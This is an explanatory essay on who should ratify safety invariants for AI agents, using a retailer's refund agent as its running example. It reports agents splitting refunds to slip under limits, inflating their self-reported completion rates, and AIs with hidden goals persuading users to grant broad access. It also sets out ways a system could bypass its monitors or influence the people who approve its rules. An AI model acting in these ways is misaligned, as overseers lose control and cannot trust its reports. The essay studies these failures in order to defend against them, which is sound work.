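# Independent ratification of safety invariants for AI systems: who may approve them

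## What a safety invariant is and what it means to ratify one

A safety invariant is a condition that an AI system must always satisfy, whatever its task. An example is "Never pay out more than a set sum without a person's approval." Companies now let AI agents move money and change records, and they write invariants to limit what the agents may do. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as payment systems and customer databases. Someone has to decide that the invariants are the right ones. That decision is called ratification, and the person, body or procedure that makes it is the approver.

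The word "invariant" comes from the theory of programming. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defines it as a formula that holds in every state of every possible run of a program. Invariance is a kind of safety property, meaning that it concerns what a program is allowed to do. Lamport uses the term "liveness" for what a program must eventually do. An agent that turns down every refund satisfies any limit on refunds, so an agent can satisfy a sound set of invariants and still be useless.

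Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, found that AI engineers used "constitution", "policy", "rule", "criterion" and "invariant" for largely the same thing, and that two teams with the same constraint in mind often had no terms in common. Whatever it is called, a rule is a safety invariant if it must hold in every state or action of the system.

### The refund agent

Take a retailer that has built an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends refund orders to the payment system. The retailer sets three invariants:

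1. No refund above 200 euros without a person's approval.
2. No customer's data shown to another customer.
3. No write access for the agent to its own rules or to the accounts that approve changes to them.

The formula for the refund limit is: for every refund r, in every state, paid(r) ∧ amount(r) > 200 ⇒ approved(r). In words, if the system has paid a refund of more than 200 euros, an approval is already on record. This rule can be an invariant even though the approval happened earlier, because, according to Lamport's 1977 work, any safety property becomes an invariant once the program has extra variables to store the relevant history.

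The conditions apply to the whole evaluated system, meaning the agent with its tools, its memory, its sub-agents and any copies or successors it creates. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) shows why with an example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own accounts. Neither can exceed the budget alone, but if both spend their full amounts, the system is $5,000 over. The write-access invariant must also cover the whole system, because a refund agent that cannot edit its own rules still breaches the invariant if it can start a sub-agent that can edit them.

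That invariant protects the other two, because an agent that could edit its rules could raise the limit instead of obeying it. The retailer's version bars the agent from making its rules either stricter or looser. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a milder version, in which a system may tighten its own policy unaided but may loosen it only through a change that a human merges.

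### Four terms and one refund

The retailer's safety invariant is a sentence stating that no refund above 200 euros may go out without a person's approval. In March the head of payments reviews a year of refund records, decides that 200 euros is the right limit, and signs the sentence, which puts it into force. This is ratification. Before launch, testers send the agent several thousand claims, including claims for 201 euros and claims with forged approvals, and look for any refund above the limit that went out without a person's approval. This is verification, which checks whether a system satisfies an invariant that has already been ratified. In June a customer asks for 340 euros back on a broken coffee machine. The agent prepares the refund, and a gate in front of the payment system holds it until a member of staff approves. The gate is enforcement, the mechanism that blocks actions that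 would break an invariant. The invariant's wording has not changed since March.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a gate of this sort and opens with the example of a refund agent. The agent's program cannot pay anyone itself. It can only produce an "intent", a data record that names the proposed action, its target and its details. An interpreter compares the record with the policy, logs a decision, and then allows the action, denies it or escalates it to a person.

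Writing a limit into the agent's instructions is much weaker than putting the forbidden action out of its reach. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a user who pressed them to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. Agents with access to every tool behaved safely in 58.3 percent of 60 runs. With a simulated layer that removed access to the deletion tools, the figure was 100 percent. Enforcement also seems to add little overhead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that checking each action against the policy in airline and retail customer-service tasks changed mean running time by under 7 percent and mean cost by under 4 percent.

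An agent's own report is not enough for verification. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) covers seven models working under written task directions. The agents satisfied between 79.6 and 86.4 percent of the directions, and their claimed completion rates were 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than their pass rates from the official evaluators.

Ratification is close to what engineers call validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "specification" to mean defining the behaviour one wants, "validation" to mean ensuring that this definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society, and "verification" to mean assessing whether the system works as specified. Ratification adds authority to validation. A consultant who studies the refund records and concludes that 200 euros is right has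 validated the limit, but it doesn't take effect until someone with authority approves it. A manager with that authority can ratify the limit by signing without reading, but this is poor ratification because the manager hasn't checked whether the limit is right.

Ratification also requires a stated condition, because an approver cannot ratify a limit that appears only in a prompt they have never seen. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) warns that an agent's authority, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human, often stay implicit in prompts, tool definitions and scripts.

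### Requirement, environment, specification, program

Why can't thorough verification make ratification unnecessary? The answer is older than AI agents. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a program relates to the purpose it serves, in a framework that, by Zave's account, reached its mature form in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It keeps apart four things that people tend to run together:

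- the requirement R, which is what the customer wants to be true in the world;
- the assumptions W about the environment, which are supposed to be true whatever the program does;
- the specification S, which is how the program must behave at its boundary with the world;
- the program P.

Two relations connect them. The specification together with the assumptions must entail the requirement, and the program must satisfy the specification. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write this as

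S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

where the sign ⊨ means that whenever the left side holds, the right side holds too. (Some texts write K for W, among them *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012).)

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so entries must never exceed coins. The computer that runs the turnstile cannot detect entries. It can detect only coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. A workable specification therefore mentions only those events, and requires the computer to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes so far equals the number of coins so far. Meeting this specification satisfies the requirement because of two facts about the turnstile: a locked barrier does not move, so pushes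 never exceed coins, and every entry needs its own push, so entries never exceed pushes. Together these give entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins. If visitors can climb over the barrier, entries can exceed pushes, and people may get in without paying even though the program meets its specification.

The refund limit has the same structure. The retailer wants no large sum to leave the company on a claim that nobody has judged to be sound (R). The software can be required to send no refund order above 200 euros without an approval record from a staff account (S). S ensures R only under the assumptions (W) that only staff can use those accounts, that they read a claim before they approve it, and that one claim leads to one refund order. The data invariant depends even more on W. The agent controls what it sends to an account but cannot see who is using it, so it can keep one customer's data from being shown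 to another only if the person logged in is the account's owner.

Verification tests P against S and takes S as given, so no amount of testing will reveal that S is the wrong condition or that W is false. Sion and April identify four gaps between what people want and what happens in production, and conclude that verification against the specification closes only the gap between S and P. They leave the question of whether S captures R to a human, who approves a "Verification Contract" setting out what must be demonstrated before release. They expect errors in W to surface in live operation. Ratification is the judgment that S and W are the right things to test against. An approver who signs the 200-euro sentence without asking about the staff accounts has examined only half of what they are approving.

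Jackson and Zave say that determining the requirements is the customer's prerogative. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) makes a similar division for AI-written code, in which a machine can decide a set of checks and humans make the one judgment that encloses them.

### A bad limit, perfectly obeyed

Suppose the retailer's main problem is small false claims. A group of fraudsters learns about the limit and files 400 claims a month for 195 euros each. The agent pays them all, so the retailer loses 78,000 euros a month. The gate never closes, and a verifier who checks every transaction correctly reports that the agent has never broken the invariant.

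Or an honest customer is owed 600 euros, and the agent, which has learned that large refunds get stuck, sends three refunds of 200. Each order obeys S, but the assumption that one claim leads to one order was false, so 600 euros are paid out without anyone reviewing the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats this kind of evasion as a central threat for customer-support agents and proposes requiring approval for any action that pays out value, whatever tool the agent uses. That may well be the better rule, but it is a different S, so it needs its own ratification.

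Something similar happened in one of the scenarios that Stettler and colleagues ran on six models. It involved a refund request above a $500 ceiling, and the right response was to pass the case to a person. No refund above the ceiling went through, so the condition as written was met. However, two of the models issued partial refunds of exactly $500 that nobody had asked for.

Better proofs don't fix a poorly specified invariant. McCann's system comes with 454 machine-checked theorems, including one that no action takes effect without an "allow" decision. Sterling proves that the invariants in his architecture hold even if the agents are malicious, but his proof doesn't cover the case where an invariant is poorly specified and the system enforces it while misbehaving in the real world. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) makes the general point that an error in the specification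 passes every check on the finished product, and calls the task this leaves to people "specification authority".

Data can inform the choice of limit, though. With McCann's log, a firm can replay past decisions under a different policy. In one replay, raising a limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of 312 denied actions. An approver can see from this how much the choice of limit matters, but the replay can't show whether the firm should have allowed those 89 actions, because that depends on its customers and losses.

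### Independent of what?

People who call for an "independent" approver can mean independence from the system or independence from the developer. The first means that the evaluated system cannot alter, choose, reward, misinform or remove the approver. The second means that the approver does not depend for money, position or information on the company that builds the system.

The head of payments may well be independent of the system. The agent cannot access her account, has no say in her appointment or pay, and does not filter the records she reads. But she is not independent of the developer, because the retailer employs her, and if her director has promised the board a launch in April, she knows what answer the director is hoping for. An outside auditor paid from a public fund is independent of the retailer, but the agent can still mislead the auditor if the auditor judges the 200-euro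 limit from a summary of past claims that the agent compiled. Invariant 3 does not prevent this, because it keeps the agent out of the approval accounts but does not restrict what the agent writes in a summary.

Most existing standards concern the verifier's independence from the developer. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades evidence by its source, from I0 (the team that builds or runs the system) to I3 (an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome). Sion and April come closer to requiring independence from the system, because the builder in their setting is an AI agent. They require that the builder's control loop cannot start, configure or terminate the verifier.

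The candidates for approver differ on both counts. A company can appoint a named human expert, set up its own review board or turn to an outside verifier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a selection committee assign the verifier and an independent fund pay it. A regulator can also ratify an invariant, and in principle the public can too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk a society accepts from an AI system. Some engineers look to version-controlled configuration, which keeps rules in files that record the author, date and approvals of every change. In *CrossAudit* (2026), for example, a human reviews each change to the rulebook that an auditing AI applies. Another AI could also be the approver.

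## Drafting invariants that an approver can judge

Engineers often write safety invariants as logical formulas because a machine can check those, and they tend to assume that people can check them too. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption on 62 adults. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a set of constraints on how one team's robots could move, then chose one of three answers to whether every plan that met the constraints would win. They chose the right answer 45 percent of the time. They did well when the constraints guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when the constraints left room for a loss, which is the case an approver most needs to catch. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

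Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. This suggests that plain wording is not enough and that an approver also needs to see what a condition does in particular cases. The result may apply less to a refund limit, which is far simpler than a rule about robots moving over time, and a head of payments knows refunds better than most of these participants knew logic.

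Drafting takes five steps:

1. Derive candidates from the written policy and from what must be true before each process may start.
2. State each candidate as a claim that a test could refute.
3. Attach the evidence that would support the claim.
4. List open questions instead of settling them silently.
5. Keep the set small.

### Where the candidates come from

Sterling gives a procedure for the first step. It starts from an ontology, a human expert's structured description of the things in a domain, what happens to them and which rules apply. The drafter derives at least one invariant from each policy rule, then asks what must hold before each process can occur. Every answer of the form "this cannot happen unless" is another invariant. The drafter also notes which data each invariant refers to, so the approver knows which records have to be accurate.

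The refund limit and the rule about customers' data come from the retailer's written policy. Two more candidate invariants come from the preconditions of the refund process: the order exists, and the customer has paid for it.

To check the list, Sterling suggests walking through the life cycle of the main thing in the domain and asking at each step whether the invariants together block every move the expert considers wrong. For example, a customer returns a 150-euro order and gets the money back, then reopens the claim a week later and gets another 150 euros. Nothing on the list so far blocks the second payment, because each refund is below the limit and the customer did pay for the order. The list therefore needs another invariant stating that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it.

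Sterling's list for the disclosure of security flaws has nine invariants. One limits how many reports can go to the same software maintainer within a set period, but leaves both the number and the period to configuration. That is sensible in a reusable template, but a draft for ratification should include both values, because someone who signs it without them has not approved any limit.

### The Verification Contract

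Claims, evidence and open questions come together in the Verification Contract, the document that Sion and April want a human to approve before anyone builds the software. Their example is a document service with the requirement "A user can read only the documents they own." A tester could interpret "read" in several ways, so the contract breaks the requirement into four guarantees:

- The service returns no document to anyone who has not logged in.
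- No request by one user returns another user's document, whether the request is direct or goes through a list, a search, a page of results or an export.
- The service rejects expired login tokens.
- The service never returns a deleted document again.

A single counterexample would refute any of these. As evidence, the contract requires tests that run whole sequences of requests and tests that feed in large numbers of altered document identifiers. It also requires the tests to catch every "mutant", a copy of the service with a deliberate fault in an access check.

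The entry ends with an open question about whether an administrator may read all documents. Taken literally, the requirement forbids it, but many companies would want some staff to have that access. Listing the question leaves the decision to the approver. Otherwise, a programmer who runs into the gap will settle it, and the approver may never hear of it. An AI drafter may miss such questions. In Sion and April's experiment, AI verifiers given only the specification raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs, but never the one about administrators.

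Ambiguities like this can greatly change the results. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an AI agent on simulated retail customer service, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to an order. In the same conversations, 30.8 percent of the agent's changes broke the rules if every change needed its own "yes", compared with 13.6 percent if one "yes" could cover a batch of announced changes.

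The length of a Verification Contract depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, because the guarantees describe what people can get the service to do from outside. A service needs the same four guarantees about documents whether it has 2,000 lines of code or is rewritten with 200,000. Adding a function, such as sharing documents, makes the contract longer because it brings new requirements. An approver can therefore keep up even when AI agents write code faster than anyone can read it. Since approval comes before the code exists, the builder also cannot fit the claims to what it built.

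The evidence required can vary with the stakes. Sion and April would require mutants for every access check but accept a few example-based tests for a formatting tool. They wrote the document-service contract as an illustration and used no contracts in their experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether approvers judge better with one.

Kumar and Jha would add a threat model, a description of what an attacker may try. Their sample specification for a clinical assistant assumes that somebody may hide instructions in a patient's chart notes, and requires the invariants to hold anyway. For the refund agent, the obvious attack is a customer claiming in a message that a manager has already agreed. The clinical specification also names the committee in charge and the two officers who must sign.

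### A checker that can say no

For some invariants, a program called a model checker can test the invariant in every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. But a pass may mean very little. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for formal specifications written by AI, warns that a model checker can pass an invariant that is trivially true. For example, "Every refund has an amount" might hold in every state without protecting anyone.

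Deepak Soni proposes a remedy in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*: every machine-checked invariant must come with deliberately broken models that the checker has to reject. Soni applies the rule to Antahkarana, a runtime (the software in which AI agents run) that lets agents learn and propose changes to their own policy. Every action in it must pass a "control ring". The ring looks at the action's category and a score for its novelty and risk, and if it allows the action, it issues a token that is good for that action only. Soni had the checker test three invariants:

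- No action takes effect without a valid token.
- No agent acts after its supervisor has paused or stopped it.
- No token works twice.

The model has 291 reachable states, and all three invariants hold in every one. Soni then broke the model in three ways, and each time the checker returned the shortest sequence of steps to a violation. An action got past the ring in 4 steps, an agent escaped its supervisor in 8, and a token was reused in 5. The broken models stay in the test suite, so the tests fail if someone later damages the checker and it starts to approve everything.

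Counterexamples also help an approver who cannot read formulas. For the refund limit, a counterexample might be a sequence in which the agent requests 150 euros on an order, the gate pays, the agent requests another 150 euros on the same order, and the gate pays again. A head of payments can say at once whether she wants to prevent that.

Checking a bounded model provides no evidence about what the model omits. Soni's 291 states cover the coordination between the ring, the tokens and the supervisor at a small scale, but not the learned component that scores the actions. The check therefore shows that no action in the model gets past the ring, but it cannot show that the ring refuses harmful actions or that the real code behaves like the model. Soni replays execution traces through the model to narrow the gap between the code and the model, but says that a gap remains. An approver who receives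 such a result should ask for a list of what the model leaves out.

### How many invariants

Soni keeps the core to six standing invariants so that a person can judge whether a given change preserves them. One later release added three capabilities and needed no new invariant. Other releases did need new ones, and the paper ends up with 32, which is a lot to hold in mind at once.

A drafter can keep the number of invariants down by looking for a condition that many bad cases share. Yu and colleagues studied nine kinds of attack in a simulated bank, in which text planted in the agent's data was meant to make it misuse an account. Three rules were enough to stop every payment to the attacker's account. For seven of the nine attacks, the deciding question was whether the user had named the target of the action. A drafter who wrote one rule per attack would give the approver nine rules to read,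 and a tenth attack might get past all of them.

### Rewriting "do not give unreasonable refunds"

Suppose the retailer's manual contains the rule "Do not give unreasonable refunds." No test can show that the agent broke this rule, because the agent can call any refund reasonable. Software may not flag such vague wording. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes an automatic checker that detected all 36 cases where a requirement had lost its acceptance criteria. However, it did not flag "fast" or "user-friendly" as vague, because neither was in its word lists.

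The drafter therefore asks the head of payments which of last year's refunds she would have refused. Suppose she picks out large refunds that nobody had looked at, and groups of small refunds on one order that added up to a large one. The drafter then writes:

A draft invariant for an agent that issues refunds could read, "Refunds on one order never total more than 200 euros unless a member of staff has approved at least that total." The evidence would include tests with sequences of refunds on one order, including a single refund of 201 euros, three refunds of 200 euros, and a payment that the agent repeats after a timeout. In other tests, a customer's message or the agent's own notes would falsely report an approval. The tests must also reject three broken gates: one that looks at each refund separately, one that accepts an approval for a different order, and one that treats any approval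 as unlimited. A replay of last year's refunds would show how many would have waited for staff. The draft assumes that only staff can write to the approval record, that they read a claim before approving it, and that the payment system reports every refund. It does not yet settle whether store vouchers count towards the 200 euros.

The refund invariant can be written as a formula that must hold for every order o in every state: refunded(o) > 200 ⇒ approved(o) ≥ refunded(o). The term refunded(o) is the sum of all refunds on the order, and approved(o) is the highest total that staff have approved for it. If staff approve 340 euros for a coffee machine, the agent can refund at most 340 euros in total.

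The tests and the broken gates show whether the software obeys the invariant. The replay helps show whether 200 euros is a sensible figure. If half of last year's refunds would have waited for staff, the head of payments may want a higher limit or more staff.

The new sentence covers less than the old one. It does nothing about fraudsters who file 400 false claims for 195 euros each on separate orders. The draft should say so, and the drafter could propose a second invariant, perhaps a monthly cap on unreviewed refunds. Otherwise the head of payments may sign believing that she has dealt with all unreasonable refunds. She also has to ratify the new wording even though she signed a 200-euro limit in March, because that limit applied to single refunds.

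### Who may draft

An AI may propose invariants as long as another party approves them. Sion and April allow an agent to draft the Verification Contract, but only an agent on the verifying side, not the one that builds the software. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and past attacks, and the rules go through a formal check and an administrator's review before deployment.

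In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) had language models translate agents' instructions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules, and the resulting rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-coded ones did. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar tool. Its documentation includes an example in which an English sentence allowing refunds of less than $500 becomes a Cedar rule. AWS also automatically checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

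The drafts need correction, though. *AIR* (2026) tested unedited safety rules that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote. They worked well overall, but some fitted only the examples in the prompt and others were too abstract to apply to a concrete risk.

AI drafters are less dependable at telling which conditions a fixed check can settle and which need someone's judgment. Code can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four language models from three companies sort 832 conditions this way. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but diverged widely on regulatory text. Of 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones code could settle, and Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

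When the four models sorted the 73 conditions in a working credit agent's rules, each wrongly assigned to code between 29 and 71 percent of the conditions that need judgment. All four agreed that code could settle 41 of the 73, and they were all wrong about seven of those. Wrongly assigning a condition to code is more dangerous than wrongly assigning it to judgment, because nobody looks at a condition again once it has gone to an automatic check.

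One of the agent's rules forbade it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a check that reads it only confirms the agent's own account, even though the name suggests that a simple lookup would be enough. A refund agent that could write to a field called "approved" would have the same problem.

The evidence is thin in places. The 73 conditions come from a single agent, and only 24 of them need judgment. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are far behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models may do better. An approver doesn't have to rely on that, because the drafter can list which fields each check reads and who can write to them. Rhodes built a filter that requires fields the agent cannot write and applies some other tests to the check itself. The filter rejected five of the seven wrong conditions, but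 it also rejected many sound ones.

### Drafting faults as the approver sees them

Some faulty rules look good on paper. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn airline and retail policies into rules for a gate, then ran simple automatic checks on the candidates. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer because the rules could not have worked properly. One retail clause said to authenticate the customer first. The model's version blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate them, so every tool would have stayed blocked.

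In a telecom example, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote the opposite rule, which banned sending the request while a bill was overdue. The automatic checks could not catch the error because the rule was well formed. Replaying old conversations exposed it, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

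| Fault | What the approver sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | A sentence that nobody could disagree with | Asking for one case just inside the line and one just outside |
| Empty condition | A check that always passes | A broken version that the check should reject |
| Deadlock | A strict and sensible-looking rule | Walking one ordinary case from start to finish |
| Inverted condition | All the right words | A replay of past cases that went well |
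| Wrong unit | A limit on each refund when the risk lies in the total | Asking how to reach the same sum in smaller steps |
| Field the agent can write | A simple lookup with a reassuring name | Asking who can write to the field |
| Silent choice | No open questions at all | Two people applying the rule separately to an awkward case |
| Missing rule | Nothing | Comparing the draft with the policy, clause by clause |

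A missing rule is the hardest fault to notice, for people as well as machines. In the retail test, the model's rules did not restrict where the agent could send a refund or stop it from exchanging an item for the same item. These two omissions account for 21 of the 40 violations that got through the gate. The researchers' hand-written rules for scoring the agent didn't fully cover the same two policy clauses either. After an audit found the gap and they fixed it, the measured violation rate with the gate in place rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent. An approver should therefore have the original policy next to the draft, with a note beside each policy clause that names the invariant covering it or explains why there is none.

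## Keeping the approver beyond the system's control

The retailer's third invariant bars the refund agent from writing to its own rules or to the accounts that approve changes to them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a simpler design, in which the agent has a built-in rule never to change its own limits and a built-in check that rejects any attempt, cannot give an unconditional guarantee if the program can rewrite all of itself.

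### Why a program cannot guarantee its own invariants

The program in their proof changes itself in rounds. In each round it reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a successor, which then runs. In symbols,

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

where e is the current source code, f_T simulates it for at most T steps, V is the evaluator that scores the simulation, M is the part that writes the changes, and e′ is the successor. V and M are themselves part of e. The code also includes a compressed description of its working parts, from which the program can rebuild its complete text.

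Zhang and colleagues first prove that such a program can turn into any other program. Suppose V accepts every change, and M writes every possible string, in order of length, into a spare area of the code, one per round. After a finite number of rounds, the spare area will hold the text of the desired program, and one more round can output that text as the successor. The program can even replace the part that does the rewriting, by putting the new version in the spare area, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old one.

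Their Corollary A1 follows in three steps:

1. Take any region of the source code that holds a safety invariant. Some finite sequence of changes rewrites it.
2. Suppose the evaluator vetoes every change to that region. The evaluator is also a region of the source code, so some sequence of changes rewrites the evaluator, and the veto disappears.
3. An invariant that must hold unconditionally therefore needs a boundary where the program cannot write, such as an external runtime, hardware or an institution.

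A second evaluator that guarded the first would not help, because it would be part of the source code too.

### How far the result reaches

The corollary shows that a program could drop its invariants, but not that a given program will. The proof can use an evaluator that accepts everything, whereas a real program already has an evaluator and makes only the changes it accepts. Zhang and colleagues agree that a stricter evaluator limits which changes happen, though not which are possible in principle. A well-built agent might keep its refund limit forever, but its developer would have to show this for that particular program. The evaluator cannot show this in general, because no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it meets a given standard of performance.

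The proof also assumes that the program can read all of its code, write any successor and have that successor run. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can read and control their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The weights are far too large to fit into the text a model can take in at once. But the theory applies directly to an agent's scaffolding, which is the ordinary code, memory and tool connections around the model. Gödel Agent, a research system, already rewrites its own scaffolding, though not the model inside it.

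The refund agent can change its limit if the limit is stored in a file that the agent's tools can write to. By the theorem, no cleverer guard in the same files would fix this. A limit in a payment gate on a machine that the agent cannot write to is outside the boundary.

An outside boundary is necessary, but the corollary gives no reason to think that any particular one is enough. For example, an outside approver who signs everything provides no protection. Zhang and colleagues describe human and institutional oversight as the only such boundary currently available. Their corollary does not support that claim, because a payment gate is an external runtime in their sense. But a gate only enforces the limit, and a system can control the person who sets that limit without changing any code.

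A system can undermine independent approval in five ways: by writing to the rules or the approval record; by appointing, configuring or dismissing the approver; by choosing what the approver sees; by rewarding the approver; or by persuading the approver. None of these requires scheming; for example, an agent that has learned to issue refunds quickly could stumble on any of them.

### Writing to the rules or the approval record

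An agent without write access may still get a tool to write for it. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that AI agents bring the problem back, because the user who asked for a task, the agent that picks an action and the software that holds the credentials may all be separate. The refund agent might ask a reporting tool to "correct" a row in the approval table, and the tool might make the change because it runs under an administrator's account.

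The agent's memory is no substitute for an approval record. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), mentions a benchmark that links agents' false memories of permission to unauthorized actions.

A tester checks this route by trying to change a rule and forge an approval with every credential that the agent and its tools hold. Reading the access settings is not enough, because they may not show what a tool will do on request. Protections in a code repository can block many of these attempts.

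### Appointing, configuring or dismissing the approver

Sion and April had software in mind when they barred the builder from controlling its verifier. For a human approver, the settings that matter are ordinary ones such as rotas, out-of-office rules, queues and deadlines. If an unanswered proposal takes effect after 48 hours, an agent can get round the approver by sending proposals while she is on holiday. An agent that can withdraw a rejected proposal and file it with another manager can choose its own approver. For an AI approver, the settings include its model, its instructions and how confident it must be to approve a proposal.

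The retailer should list every setting that decides who receives a proposal, how that person or program judges it, and what happens if no one responds. The agent should not be able to change any of these settings. If nobody answers, the old rule should stay in force, and a rejected proposal should go back to the approver who rejected it.

### Choosing what the approver sees

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps of a system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of information came from. The head of payments may be entirely independent of the agent on the authority map. But if the agent writes her monthly report on refunds, the information map will show that she depends completely on the agent. The agent could mislead her without writing anything false, by leaving out the claims it paid in instalments.

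An automatic monitor can fail in the same way. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) constructs a case in which a coding agent may run tests but may not send data over the network. The software around the agent reloads its settings and gains a network tool, but the monitor is not updated. The agent then asks to run a test that passes its output to an outside server, and the monitor approves because its rules allow running tests. It can approve any number of such requests while applying its rules correctly. Stricter rules of the same kind would not help, because the monitor would still be treating the agent as it was before the reload.

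A ratified limit can become outdated when the system gains new abilities. If the head of payments set a limit of 200 euros for an agent that could only send refunds, she needs to be told if it gains a tool for issuing vouchers, before it uses that tool. To check whether the monthly report she receives is accurate and representative, someone can compare it with a random sample of refunds taken directly from the payment system.

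### Rewarding the approver

Suppose the head of payments earns a bonus when the average refund takes less than a day. A tighter limit sends more refunds to staff, which raises the average time and puts her bonus at risk. The agent's speed in preparing claims also affects the average, so the agent could make a loose limit profitable for her even if nobody intended that.

Training can reward an AI approver for approving the system's proposals. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots. A retailer that retrained its approving model each month on the agent's successful proposals could end up with a model that approves whatever the agent proposes.

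The check is to write down what the approver gains from a yes and from a no, and then remove whatever the agent can affect. Time belongs on the list as well as money. If a refusal requires a two-page explanation and an approval takes one click, the agent can wear an approver down just by sending more proposals. (Who pays an outside auditor matters too, but mainly for independence from the developer.)

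### Persuading the approver

An agent that cannot bypass, replace, mislead or reward an approver may still argue to them for a looser limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who practised beforehand, researched their issues and could win bonuses of £1,000.

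The AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, and by 6 points more than the debaters did. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

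Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. They restricted length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

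The experts in this study were the AI's competitors, and the people it persuaded were online survey participants. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI could talk a head of payments into a limit that her own records contradict. She knows the subject, can look things up, and has to make a decision instead of moving a slider. She also works with the agent every day, which might make her warier or more trusting than participants who were talking to strangers. But the result is a good reason not to let her settle the limit in a live chat with the agent, where it can make more claims than she can check and she may be poor at judging whether it is telling the truth.

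Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect ratification, because an approval stays in force after the belief behind it has faded. But it suggests that having the approver review the limits again some months later could identify any they would no longer approve.

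An experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles an approver's decision. In it, 120 people each did four tasks with an AI that had a hidden goal in two of them. In one task, the AI was a coding assistant that tried to obtain read and write access to the person's entire home directory. Across the tasks, an AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 percent of the time. When a second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned the person, the rate fell to 30.4 percent.

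The warnings also made people working with an honest AI 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. This was less clearly a harm in the file-access task, where people who received warnings usually offered the honest assistant narrower access, such as a few specific files, instead of refusing outright. Offering narrower access is often what a careful approver should do. A warning model is a useful extra, but nearly a third of the manipulation attempts still worked, and these participants were not experts either.

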